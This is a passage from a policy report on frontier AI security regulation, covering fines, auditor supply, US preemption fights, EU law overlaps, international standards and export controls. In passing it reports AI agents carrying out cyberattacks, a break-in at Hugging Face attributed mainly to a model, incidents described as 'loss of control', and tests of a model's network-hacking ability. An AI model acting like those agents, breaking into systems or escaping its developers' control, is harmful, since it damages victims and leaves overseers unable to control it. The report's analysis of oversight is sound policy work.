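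Procurement conditions work only if the company wants the contract and the government can do without the product. Companies seem to want the contracts. Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, reported that technology companies were pitching safety ideas to keep their federal work. The second condition is less likely to hold. Mitch and colleagues note that when FedRAMP was slow to approve providers, some agencies used services without authorisation. A military that depended on one company's model might be equally reluctant to stop using it after a failed audit.

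The unsigned November paper proposes adding liability to these conditions. It argues that legal protections written for makers of traditional weapons can shield AI companies when their models fail. Defence contractors would have to disclose known risks and serious security incidents to the government. They could be liable for the resulting harm if they knowingly concealed serious risks, recklessly disregarded warnings or misrepresented how safe a system was.

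### Penalties

The maximum fines vary widely. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) gives the figures for one of the federal bills, which would require developers to keep the ability to shut down their systems.

| Rule | Maximum penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 3 per cent of yearly worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | In force |
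| California, SB 53 | $1 million per violation | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | From 1 January 2027 |
| June draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act | $1 million a day | Replaced by the July bill |
| AI Kill Switch Act | $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order | Bill |
| White House Accord and Executive Order 14409 review | None | Voluntary |

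A fine changes a developer's behaviour only if it outweighs what the developer saves by neglecting security. Suppose, as before, that a developer is $30 million a year better off without a safeguard. If the regulator catches one offender in four, the fine must be at least $120 million to cancel that gain.

The EU's cap reaches that amount for a developer with about $4 billion in yearly turnover. A fine of $1 million a day would reach it in four months, and California's fines would reach it only after 120 separate violations. The company could owe California $40 million if a court counted each of the 40 unapproved copies as a violation, but only $1 million if the court treated them as one broken promise. California's fines alone are therefore too small to change a large developer's spending, although the publicity may cost it more.

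Regulators also rarely impose the maximum penalty. In the regimes that Mitch and colleagues studied, officials usually gave companies a plan and a deadline to fix the problem, and punished only serious, repeated or wilful violations. This is sensible when a company reports its own mistake, but it works less well if companies know they will never be fined.

On 16 November, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI to hold it responsible for cyberattacks by its agents. According to ITPro, he described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". OpenAI called the suit unfair. The case concerns the company's testing rather than the theft of weights, but it could show how much a court expects a developer to have known about its own systems.

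### Whether there are enough auditors

Several critics doubt that enough qualified auditors exist. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a response to OpenAI's June proposals, notes that no system of certified assessors exists yet and predicts that building one will take years. Gottheimer argues that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews.

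The shortage of auditors depends on what they have to check. Many firms already audit passwords, access lists and logs for banks and cloud companies, and they could find the unapproved copies in the example. Far fewer people can imitate a foreign intelligence service, and many of those work for governments. Auditing the containment of AI agents is newer and may be getting harder. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports mandatory audits, told AP that more powerful models are harder to oversee.

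A certificate from a poor auditor can be worse than none, because customers and regulators may rely on it. In the payment card industry, researchers found that some approved scanning tools missed known weaknesses, so merchants with serious security flaws received certificates.

Frontier AI has one advantage in that few companies need auditing, whereas the health privacy law covers more than a million organisations. If 12 frontier developers each needed a team of ten auditors for three months a year, the work would require the equivalent of 30 full-time auditors. Training and vetting that many before the Illinois audits begin is feasible, at least for the ordinary controls.

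Having so few clients would also make auditors depend heavily on each one. If four audit firms shared the 12 developers equally, each would lose a third of this work when one client left, which would make the "soft pressure" to please that client much stronger. California's idea of letting officials assign the auditors would help more than just licensing additional firms. The state's decision could also affect other jurisdictions; *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument about California's implementation of SB 53 in general. The auditors could begin with the controls that existing firms know how to test, while government specialists test defences against attacks that only a state could mount.

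## Aligning federal and state rules in the United States

When several states require evidence of the same safeguards, a developer may have to provide it several times. If California and New York copied Illinois's yearly audit but each required its own audit firm, a developer whose audit takes ten people three months would have to host thirty people. It would pay about three times as much, and twenty more outsiders would learn how it protects its weights. A single national rule could prevent this, but it could also cancel protections that only the states provide.

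### What misaligned rules cost

In 2023 the White House Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) asked how overlapping federal, state and foreign cybersecurity rules affected companies. Its *Summary of the 2023 Cybersecurity Regulatory Harmonization Request for Information* (2024) reports 86 responses covering 11 of the country's 16 critical infrastructure sectors. Many came from membership organisations, so the responses together represented more than 15,000 businesses, states and other bodies.

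The main complaint was that compliance work takes money and staff away from defending systems. A council representing financial companies said many security chiefs in its sector spent 30 to more than 50 per cent of their time on compliance. The Aerospace Industries Association said its industry wanted fewer duplicate audits and fewer system changes to suit individual agencies, not weaker security.

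The R Street Institute, a think tank, later used software to analyse the wording of all 86 replies. Its paper *Decoding Organizations’ Responses to U.S. Cybersecurity Regulatory Harmonization Efforts with Data Science* sorts the respondents into five groups and estimates how much of each group's text sounds negative about harmonisation.

| Group | Responses | Negative text |
|---|---|---|
| Trade associations | 35 | 45% |
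| Critical infrastructure organisations | 21 | 71% |
| Cybersecurity organisations | 15 | 69% |
| Consulting firms | 9 | 56% |
| Technology companies | 6 | 17% |

A bank that complains about duplicate audits may sound negative even if it wants regulators to harmonise their rules, so these percentages don't reliably measure support for harmonisation. R Street's reading of the themes is more useful. It found that most respondents wanted rules tailored to their own industry, whereas ONCD had asked about a common baseline for all industries. Harmonisation may be popular partly because each company has in mind a version that suits it.

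Infrastructure organisations and trade associations sent 56 of the 86 replies. They mostly represent regulated companies, which have an interest in lighter rules. The 30 to 50 per cent figure is the security chiefs' own estimate, from an industry with many regulators. The consultation did not measure whether companies with fewer overlapping rules suffer fewer breaches.

The consultation provides even less evidence about frontier AI developers, because none of R Street's five groups consists of AI developers and no state had a frontier AI law at the time. Developers now face three such laws with nearly identical security clauses, so duplication probably costs them far less than it costs a large bank. That could change if more states add their own audits or technical rules.

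The reforms since then have been modest. ONCD began to explore a pilot in which regulators in part of one infrastructure sector would accept each other's findings, and expected to complete the pilot in 2025. In July 2024 Senators Gary Peters and James Lankford proposed a committee to align federal agencies' cybersecurity rules, but their bill did not pass before that Congress ended. The White House listed its harmonisation initiative as completed, although R Street pointed out that the government had only established it. These efforts mainly concerned federal regulators and gave AI developers no common national baseline.

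### Copying another state's law

States can align their rules without waiting for Congress by adopting the definitions and duties in another state's law, so that developers can use much the same framework in both states. New York and Illinois adopted California's compute threshold, revenue threshold and clause on securing weights. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) relays the view of lawyers at DLA Piper that a federal draft from June also drew on the three state laws.

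Governments can copy each other's rules without a formal agreement, but the copies can diverge. New York shortened California's reporting deadline, and Illinois added an audit. Officials in each state also interpret the shared wording for themselves. If New York decided that describing security "in detail" meant stating how many people can copy the weights, California would not have to follow. States can also copy a law's weaknesses, as New York did when it limited reportable thefts to those that cause death or injury.

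The White House has tried to stop other states from copying California's rules. In February 2026 it told the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286, a bill with California's thresholds and 15-day reporting deadline. Broadband Breakfast reports that the bill cleared a House committee without dissent before it died in the Senate. Its Republican sponsor, Doug Fiefia, plans to reintroduce it.

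### Deference clauses

A deference clause leaves a state's law in force but lets companies comply with it by following another rule. California's SB 53 contains one for incident reports. The state's Office of Emergency Services designates a federal law, regulation or guidance document, which must be intended to address catastrophic risk and have reporting standards substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. If a developer declares that it will follow the federal document, California treats the developer as compliant with the state's reporting rules as long as it meets the federal standards.

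A developer that breaks the designated federal rule also breaks California law, so the state can still seek a fine. Even federal guidance with no penalties of its own can become enforceable this way. The state can also withdraw the designation if the federal document no longer qualifies.

The clause doesn't extend to the framework that covers weight security. If NIST published a security standard for model weights, a developer that met it would still have to publish and follow a framework in California. Legislators could extend the clause to security, but equivalence would be harder to judge. Officials can easily compare two reporting deadlines, but they need technical skill to decide whether two sets of safeguards stop the same attackers.

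### Preemption from the moratorium to the floor

Under the US Constitution, valid federal law prevails over conflicting state law. Congress can specify which state laws a statute displaces. Courts can also set a state law aside if a company can't obey both laws, or if the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve.

The first attempt, led by Senator Ted Cruz, would have placed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws without putting federal safety rules in their place. Supporters attached the moratorium to a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July 2025 to remove it. In November, Republican leaders considered adding a ban to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. That attempt also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Common Dreams' *Trump Calls for GOP to Ram Through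 AI Regulation Ban* (2025) quotes the consumer group Public Citizen as asking for strong national protections "as a regulatory floor" instead of a ban.

President Trump then signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. It directed the Attorney General to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and it cut off states with "onerous" AI laws from some federal broadband money. *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* (Lennett, 2026) explains that the White House followed in March with a framework asking Congress to preempt state laws that impose "undue burdens".

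An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but it can put pressure on a state. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act with a weaker law in May 2026, before any court had ruled on lawsuits by the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI. The lawsuits may have contributed to that decision. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes these events and a later Federal Trade Commission proposal to treat laws like Colorado's as partly preempted. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law.

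The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft published on 4 June 2026, proposed federal duties in exchange for preemption. For three years, it would have barred states from regulating how companies build models, but not how people use AI. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the federal transparency and audit duties would have expired at the same time unless Congress renewed them. Members of both parties opposed the draft. Republican Representative Chip Roy called preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

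The FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July, narrowed the ban but dropped the three-year limit. Section 9 of the House text bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosing how they manage catastrophic risk, undergoing outside audits and reporting incidents. States would keep laws that apply to everyone, rules on the use of AI, protections for children and conditions on their own purchases. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the targets, although the word "new" could suggest that existing laws survive.

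The three areas do not include security measures themselves. A state could argue that it may still require encryption or two-person approval as long as it doesn't make developers publish, audit or report anything. If courts agreed, a bill meant to prevent a patchwork could encourage states to write separate technical rules that no outsider would check.

On 19 November Trahan announced a switch to floor preemption, under which state laws more protective than the federal one would remain in force. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) noted ten days later that she had not released the full text. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not endorsed the changes, and Lau and colleagues report that she may go ahead without him.

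Democrats won both chambers in November, by at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. If the current Congress doesn't pass the July bill, it will lapse when the new one begins in January, and its supporters would have to reintroduce it. Democrats will be four votes short of the 60 that most bills need to overcome a Senate filibuster and well short of the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto, so a federal floor would need Republican support.

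States may act sooner, since Democrats also took full control of six more state governments. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that, at a conference on 1 December, neither Fiefia nor EPIC's director, Alan Butler, expected a comprehensive federal AI law within a year.

### What would happen to an Illinois audit

From 2028, Illinois will require yearly outside audits that cover what large developers promise about weight security. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would require a very similar audit, but for a different set of companies. Illinois classifies frontier developers as large based only on revenue, which must exceed $500 million a year. The FRONTIER Act's revenue threshold is far lower, at $50 million over the previous 36 months, but the developer must also have spent at least $1 billion on AI in that time.

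Illinois would audit a developer that has trained a frontier model and earns $600 million a year, whether it has spent $800 million or $2 billion on AI over the three years. The federal bill would audit it in the second case but not the first.

Under a federal ceiling, Illinois could not enforce its audit against either company. The July clause exempts anyone who builds or owns an AI model from state audit rules on catastrophic risk, even if the federal audit doesn't apply to them. The company that spent $800 million would therefore face neither audit. An engineer there could keep copying weights without the approval the company's framework promised, and no outside auditor would have to check.

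Under a federal floor, Illinois could keep auditing that company because its rule is more protective. The federal rule on stolen weights would replace Illinois's weaker one, so the company would have to report a theft even if nobody had been hurt. The company would follow parts of both laws without facing contradictory requirements.

Under a deference clause, by contrast, Congress would leave the Illinois law alone, and Illinois would accept the federal audit in place of its own. The company that spent $2 billion could send Illinois its federal audit report and avoid a second audit. The smaller spender would still need an audit, but it could choose one that met the federal standard.

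| Arrangement | Developer that spent $800 million | Developer that spent $2 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | No required audit | Federal audit |
| Floor | Illinois audit | Federal audit, plus any stricter Illinois requirements |
| Deference clause for audits | Illinois audit, or a voluntary one to the federal standard | Federal audit accepted by Illinois |

The floor works only if someone can decide which law is more protective. By this measure, Illinois audits more companies, but the federal bill has the stronger rule on reporting theft. The bill would also require a new Commerce Department official, the Under Secretary for AI Security, to set minimum requirements for frameworks, including their security provisions. Only a duty-by-duty comparison would give a clear answer, but companies would then have to keep track of both laws. If the bill doesn't assign the decision to anyone, the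 courts will have to make it, which could take years.

The bill's timing would create another gap. The July clause has no start date, so it would displace the state laws on the day the bill became law, but the first federal frameworks and audits would not be due until a year later. If the president signed the bill on 1 March 2027, California could no longer make a developer publish its security practices, and no federal rule would require this until March 2028. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, in a statement published by Capitol Releases, called the bill the strongest federal proposal so far but asked Congress to keep the state laws in force until their replacements are ready, which Congress could do by adding one sentence to the bill.

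### Who wants a single national rule

Trade associations argue that companies operating nationwide need one set of rules. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) estimates that preempting state AI laws would be worth about $600 billion to the federal government through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue that CCIA expects from faster AI adoption. The estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions and covers state AI laws in general, so readers can infer almost nothing from it about the cost of securing model weights.

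CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, makes a better argument about contradictory rules. He pointed out that some online safety laws make websites check users' ages while other rules limit the personal information they may collect or keep to do so. Detailed state security rules could create similar conflicts. For example, one state might require a developer to keep access logs for three years while another required it to delete staff data after one. The current security clauses don't conflict because each lets the developer choose its own practices. Schruers also worries about the cost to small businesses, but this matters less for laws that apply only to companies training models with more than 10²⁶ operations.

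OpenAI has supported preemption since at least March 2025, when it asked the White House to shield companies that worked voluntarily with the federal government from state AI laws. That August it proposed to California's governor, Gavin Newsom, that the state treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the EU's Code of Practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The best argument for this is that federal evaluators can use classified intelligence about attackers, which a state office may never see. But a voluntary agreement is a poor substitute for a law if the company can leave it or negotiate its terms. California's actual clause avoids this problem by making the federal standard enforceable once a developer chooses it.

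State lawmakers answer that Congress has had years to act and has passed nothing. In June, 203 of them from 42 states signed a letter against the three-year freeze, warning that technology companies would use it to challenge state laws in court. Fiefia, one of the signatories, told the December conference that "three years is a lifetime in AI". He also said states should handle matters such as child safety and fraud, while the federal government deals with catastrophic risks that cross state lines. Under that division, the theft of a frontier model would be a federal matter, since a thief in another country can use the model to attack people in every state.

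The July bill would let states help enforce the rules, but only the federal ones. A state attorney general who opted in could sue a developer for up to $1 million per violation per day. The US Attorney General could join the case, or put it on hold by suing over the same violation. States could therefore act if federal officials ignored a violation. If the federal rules were a ceiling, however, a state that thought them too weak could not impose stricter ones.

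Safety and consumer groups disagree about how much preemption to accept. A safety group told Roll Call that the June draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had criticised that draft, backed the FRONTIER Act after its sponsors narrowed the preemption, according to Capitol Releases. EPIC wants Congress to match the strongest state protections. The case for a federal floor is that states could correct a standard set too low without waiting for Congress to change the law.

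Schruers and Butler disagree less than it seems. Schruers said that preemption "for its own sake is not really an objective" and that the goal is a harmonised national approach. Butler argued that a strong enough federal law could provide a common standard, and ordinary conflict rules could handle the remaining clashes. If the federal bill covered any developer that met either its revenue test or its spending test, it would cover both companies in the audit example, and few state duties would remain stricter than federal ones.

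A federal floor would then cost developers little. States could accept the federal audit through deference clauses, so developers would not have to hire extra auditors. States could still add a duty if attackers found a weakness that the federal rules had missed.

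## Aligning rules within the EU and between countries

The European Union has one AI law for its 27 member countries, so the American dispute over preemption has no close equivalent there. However, EU laws on different subjects overlap: the AI Act, the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) for digital products, and NIS2 for important services. Internationally, no legislature can override another country's rules, so governments rely on shared guidance, common technical standards and a willingness to accept each other's checks.

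### One developer under three EU laws

Suppose a Californian developer offers its model in Europe through a German subsidiary. It sells a desktop chat app and also lets businesses connect their own software to the model over the internet.

| Law | What triggers it | What the company must protect | Main gap for frontier security |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55 | Offering a general-purpose model with systemic risk in the EU | The model and its physical infrastructure | May not cover models for internal research only |
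| CRA, main duties from 11 December 2027 | Selling a digital product, such as the app | The product and the remote service it needs to work | Leaves out the company's wider network |
| NIS2, through national laws | Running a listed service, such as cloud computing, as a medium-sized or larger company | The networks and systems behind its operations and services | Has no specific rules on model weights |

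The CRA and NIS2 can both apply within a developer's data centre. The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) counts a remote service as part of a product if the manufacturer is responsible for the service and the product needs it to perform one of its functions. The chat app can't answer without the model, so the servers that run the model for it probably fall under the CRA. The computers that train the next model do not, because the law does not cover risks to a manufacturer's network as a whole. When the same servers handle requests from a bank's software, the developer is probably running a cloud service under NIS2. The AI Act's duty applies to the model on any of these machines.

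The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) calls the result a "regulatory jungle" but notes that the EU has tried to avoid double burdens by linking its laws. The clearest link is Article 12 of the CRA, which helps manufacturers whose product is also a high-risk AI system, such as an app that ranks job applicants. The app counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements if three conditions hold:

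- the app meets the CRA's essential security requirements;
- the manufacturer's procedures for handling vulnerabilities meet them too;
- the manufacturer's declaration of conformity demonstrates the level of protection that the AI Act demands.

Recital 77 of the EU AI Act sets out the same principle. The third condition matters because the AI Act names attacks such as data poisoning, which the CRA's general list does not. The manufacturer must show separately that the app is accurate and robust. One accredited assessor can check the app against both laws if the authorities have confirmed that the assessor is competent to do so.

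This shortcut covers AI products, but a frontier developer's duty to protect its model comes from Article 55 of the AI Act, which Article 12 of the CRA doesn't mention. The developer could show its CRA paperwork to the European AI Office as evidence, but the Office would not have to accept it.

Complying with NIS2 does not automatically satisfy Article 55 either. *Interplay between the AI Act and the EU digital legislative framework* (Graux, Garstka and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Parliament, found that NIS2 and the AI Act overlap most in incident reporting and in managing supply-chain risks. The supply-chain overlap is useful for frontier developers because Appendix 4 of the Code of Practice imposes no general duty to vet suppliers, whereas NIS2 requires companies to manage the security of their supply chains. A developer under both laws therefore has better legal protection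 against compromised equipment than the Code alone would provide.

The two cybersecurity laws also differ in how much freedom they leave to member states. For the matters it covers, the CRA stops countries from adding their own security requirements before a product can go on sale. NIS2 sets minimum requirements that countries can exceed. Germany could therefore demand more of the developer's cloud business than France does, but it could not block sales of the chat app for failing an extra German security test.

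*Uncovering challenges of cybersecurity cross regulation in EU legislation* argues that the differing thresholds, procedures and timescales of these laws overcomplicate daily work. Graux and colleagues recommend starting with joint guidance and mutual recognition of assessments, then making light amendments, and eventually consolidating EU digital law. They expect the overlaps to hurt small European firms more than multinationals, which can better absorb the cost. Frontier developers are mostly multinationals, so duplicated paperwork is a weaker argument for lightening their duties than for small firms.

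The Commission could still remove some of the duplication without reducing security by publishing a list of the NIS2 records, such as access reviews and supplier checks, that the AI Office accepts as evidence under Article 55. This would fit the Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Simplifying European AI Regulation*, which calls for clearer and more consistent rules rather than deregulation. A fuller solution would copy the arrangement for banks, where DORA, the EU's cybersecurity law for finance, takes precedence over NIS2. That would make sense only if the frontier rules covered everything NIS2 covers, which Appendix 4 does not.

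### How a standard gains legal force in Europe

A harmonised standard begins with a request from the Commission to a European standards body. Experts draft the text, national standards organisations comment and vote, and the Commission then decides whether to cite it in the EU's Official Journal. Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026) explains that such a standard remains voluntary, but that citation gives companies that follow it a presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

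Suppose a cited standard called for monthly reviews of access to model weights. The AI Office would have to presume that a developer doing these reviews met the part of the law the standard covers, unless it had evidence to the contrary. A developer that reviewed access twice a year would have to justify its own method. The Code of Practice is weaker because it helps a developer demonstrate compliance but creates no such presumption.

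In May 2023 the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to deliver standards supporting the AI Act by 30 April 2025. They missed the deadline, and legislators later postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, partly because companies had no standards to follow. The request concerned high-risk systems, so meeting the deadline would still not have produced a standard for protecting frontier models.

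| Document | Intended for | Presumption under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| CEN-CENELEC draft prEN 18282 on cybersecurity | High-risk AI systems | If finished and cited |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | AI systems in general | Only if the Commission cites it |
| ISO/IEC 42001 on managing AI | Any organisation that develops or uses AI | Only if it becomes a European standard and the Commission cites it |
| NIST's SP 800-53 overlays | Several uses of AI, with one planned for developers | None, though useful as evidence |
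| SL5 Task Force draft | Frontier laboratories | None |

The European standards closest to having legal force cover AI products, while the document written for frontier laboratories is a draft from a private group. The Commission could close this gap by requesting a standard for Article 55.

An international standard could link requirements across jurisdictions. CEN can adopt an ISO standard as a European standard, and laws in California, New York and Illinois require developers to describe in their frameworks how they incorporate international standards. The same standard could therefore support a presumption of conformity in Europe and an enforceable commitment in California.

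Companies already take part in this work. According to OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, the company contributes to the ISO/IEC committee on AI and to Appia, an initiative to make assessment practices work across organisations and countries. CIO Dive notes that in its governance framework, OpenAI cites the EU's Code and promises to draw on national and international standards. Developers know which controls are practical, but they have a reason to favour the ones they already use.

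### What agencies and institutes can do together

National cyber agencies can move faster than standards bodies because they don't need a formal vote. After 18 countries endorsed guidelines in 2023, agencies from the US, UK, Australia and New Zealand published joint advice on AI data security in May 2025. Such advice is not binding, but it can influence how regulators apply binding rules, because the EU's Code asks developers to compare their safeguards with it. Regulators can also copy its wording, knowing that experts in several countries have accepted it.

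Cooperation between AI institutes now extends to joint testing. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) assessed the hacking ability of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) report in *Sovereign by necessity?* that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps of a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded in six or seven. The testers had switched off the American models' system-level safeguards, so the comparison doesn't show what ordinary customers could do with those models.

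Two governments can therefore agree on a test, run it and publish a common result within a week of a model's release. But Kimi K3 was an easy case, since Moonshot planned to publish the weights a few days later and had little to hide. The institutes also measured what the model could do, not how well its developer protected it. Jointly inspecting a laboratory's defences would require far more trust.

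### OpenAI's proposal for international standards

On 21 September 2026, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called on the United States to lead work with other countries on standards for frontier models. Its main concern is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of developing their successors. OpenAI argued that countries can't easily compare risks or respond together while they use different evaluations, reporting rules and definitions of an incident, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI*.

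CAISI and national industry bodies would run the process, building on a network of institutes in countries including the UK, Japan, India, Kenya and France. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards*, lists three subjects that the standards could cover:

- how to measure progress towards self-improvement and the amount of autonomous research inside a company;
- which automated research processes should trigger immediate human review;
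- how to classify, track and report incidents, with common severity levels.

An OpenAI official told Axios that the incident standards should cover events during testing as well as in real use (Curi, 2026, *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways to track*). The Hugging Face break-in would count under such a standard, even though the model mainly responsible was never on sale. OpenAI also wants secure channels through which governments and infrastructure operators can warn each other about new vulnerabilities.

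None of the three subjects is the protection of model weights, though the incident standard comes closest. It could fix a weakness in several current laws by classifying the theft of a frontier model as severe even if nobody was hurt. But a common severity scale would not decide who must report, so two countries could give a theft the same grade while only one required the company to report it.

OpenAI says the standards "would not be licenses, mandatory prerelease review, or approval requirements", and that each government would decide how to use them. Twelve days earlier, it had asked Congress for compulsory checks of a model's alignment before deployment and for stronger cybersecurity requirements, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*. The two positions are compatible if countries share the measurements and each sets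 its own requirements for developers. That would be easier to negotiate than a treaty, but developers would face different obligations in different countries.

OpenAI's position has developed over the year. In May it supported a US-led global body with China as a member (*OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog*, The Express Tribune, 2026). In July its chief executive, Sam Altman, named aviation rules, financial standards and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as models (SiliconANGLE, 2026). That month, *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) described a sequence in which state laws lead to a national standard and then to a US-led global framework.

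OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, would require developers to show that they had sufficient safeguards before their models passed each of a series of capability thresholds. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that the first threshold would focus on whether people can monitor the model. OpenAI suggests comparing models partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Perplexity takes little computation, but results are comparable only if laboratories use the same text and the same way of counting. It also doesn't directly measure how well a model can hack or how hard the model would be to steal.

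American leadership has a practical advantage because most frontier developers are American and CAISI already tests their models. CAISI would need steady funding. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that a House draft from June would have authorised $100 million a year. Other countries may object because CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which in June 2026 stopped a developer from supplying its best models to their companies and governments.

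### Whether an Illinois audit could satisfy the AI Office

The Californian developer would save time if the AI Office accepted its yearly Illinois audit, but the AI Office and the Illinois regulator would first have to agree on several points.

| What would have to match | Illinois audit | What the AI Office needs |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | More than 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in yearly revenue | More than 10²⁵ operations, whatever the revenue |
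| Question | Did the company follow the law and its own framework? | Do its safeguards meet a suitable security goal? |
| Protected assets | Unreleased weights, against unauthorised changes or transfer | The model and its infrastructure, including against unauthorised access |
| Independence | No financial interest between auditor and developer | Assurance that a reviewer is competent and impartial |
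| Timing | Once a year | Before a model reaches the market and after important changes |
| Evidence | Auditor may have to read unredacted papers on site and take no copies | Full Model Report, and further records on request |

The hardest difference to resolve is in what each reviewer checks. Suppose the developer's framework lets one engineer copy the model weights alone at night, as long as the system logs the copy. Engineers did this 40 times last year, and the system logged every copy. The Illinois auditor would find full compliance with the framework. The AI Office could conclude from the same 40 entries that a single dishonest engineer could steal the model, so the safeguards don't meet a goal that has to cover theft by insiders.

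The AI Office could therefore accept the auditor's factual findings without accepting its conclusion. If it trusted the auditor to have sampled the logs properly, it would not need to sample them again and could spend its time assessing whether the rule was safe. To make this possible, the developer could hire one audit team for both purposes and agree in advance that the team may share its working papers with the AI Office. The team would answer the Illinois and European questions in separate chapters.

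A formal agreement would be more difficult. The AI Act allows assessors from countries that have an agreement with the EU to check high-risk systems, but it has no similar procedure for frontier models. Illinois also could not sign such an agreement without the consent of Congress, which the US Constitution requires for agreements between states and foreign powers. A federal audit would give the EU a national counterpart. *US Federal* (Samp, Tobey and colleagues, 2026) reports that the June draft of the Great American AI Act would have created such an audit, but Congress has not passed the act.

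Regulators in other industries have been slow to accept each other's checks. The EU and the US signed a mutual recognition agreement in 1998, but did not start relying on each other's inspections of medicine factories until November 2017. The US regulator finished assessing all the EU countries' inspectorates in 2019. In IT security, about 30 countries accept each other's product certificates under an arrangement called Common Criteria. Since 2014 they have normally done so only up to the second of seven levels of scrutiny, and they can insist on their own checks above it. Frontier AI regulators could probably accept each other's checks on passwords, logs and encryption long before they trusted each other's judgement on defences against spies.

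### Secrecy and foreign inspectors

Sending security evidence abroad increases the risk of leaks, because a developer can't judge how well a foreign ministry protects its files. Regulators could instead read the evidence at the developer's site or share only their conclusions. If they share only conclusions, the foreign regulator has to trust people it did not choose.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a technical alternative for testing another country's model, using confidential computing. The developer loads the encrypted weights, the foreign tester loads its questions, and the chip runs only a program that both sides have approved. The chip outputs only the score, so the tester never obtains the weights and the developer never sees the questions. The tester can then compare the weights' digital fingerprint with that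 of the version customers use, to check that the developer has not substituted a safer model.

Scher and Thiergart warn that existing chips may not withstand attacks by a well-resourced state, the attacker that matters most here. The method also tests only the model, not the building around it. Physical inspections need no new technology, but the developer has to admit foreign inspectors. An inspector can check guards, entry records and the registry of copies without access to the weights, so most security inspections should not require it.

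If tests are classified, a protected chip could keep the American questions secret from a European regulator, but the regulator would then receive a score without knowing what it measured. The US review under Executive Order 14409 was even harder for other countries to recognise, because its requirements were not public. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* argued in June that the administration itself did not seem to know which standards a company had to meet. Another country can't accept a pass as equivalent to its own without written criteria for passing.

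### Export controls

Under export controls, a company may need a licence to cooperate with a foreign regulator. The order that shut down Anthropic's two most advanced models in June 2026 required the company to get a licence before providing them to any foreign person, including foreigners living in the United States. Woodward and Rogoyski explain that the company could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled the models for everyone. Businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning.

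While such an order is in force, a European official who wants to test a model under the AI Act would probably need American permission. An audit firm in Chicago might also have to keep its foreign employees away from the work. The two governments could solve this with a standing exemption that lets regulators and approved auditors test and inspect models, but nothing more. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend negotiated guarantees of access for a broader reason, since they expect frontier models to become important for defending national infrastructure.

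The US once tried to spread its security requirements through export controls. The AI diffusion rule of January 2025 restricted exports of advanced chips and of the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Data centre operators that wanted general permission to install large numbers of chips abroad had to meet security conditions, including FedRAMP's high-level controls for cloud services. Even a data centre in a country with no AI law would have had to meet these conditions to get the chips.

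This could have raised security in many countries without any foreign legislation. However, the rule gave the most favourable treatment to 18 allies, including only ten of the EU's 27 members, so a company could have faced different American conditions in Germany and Poland. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, two days before most of it was due to apply. Countries that adjust their security to another government's export rules can lose the common standard as soon as that government changes the rules.

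### China

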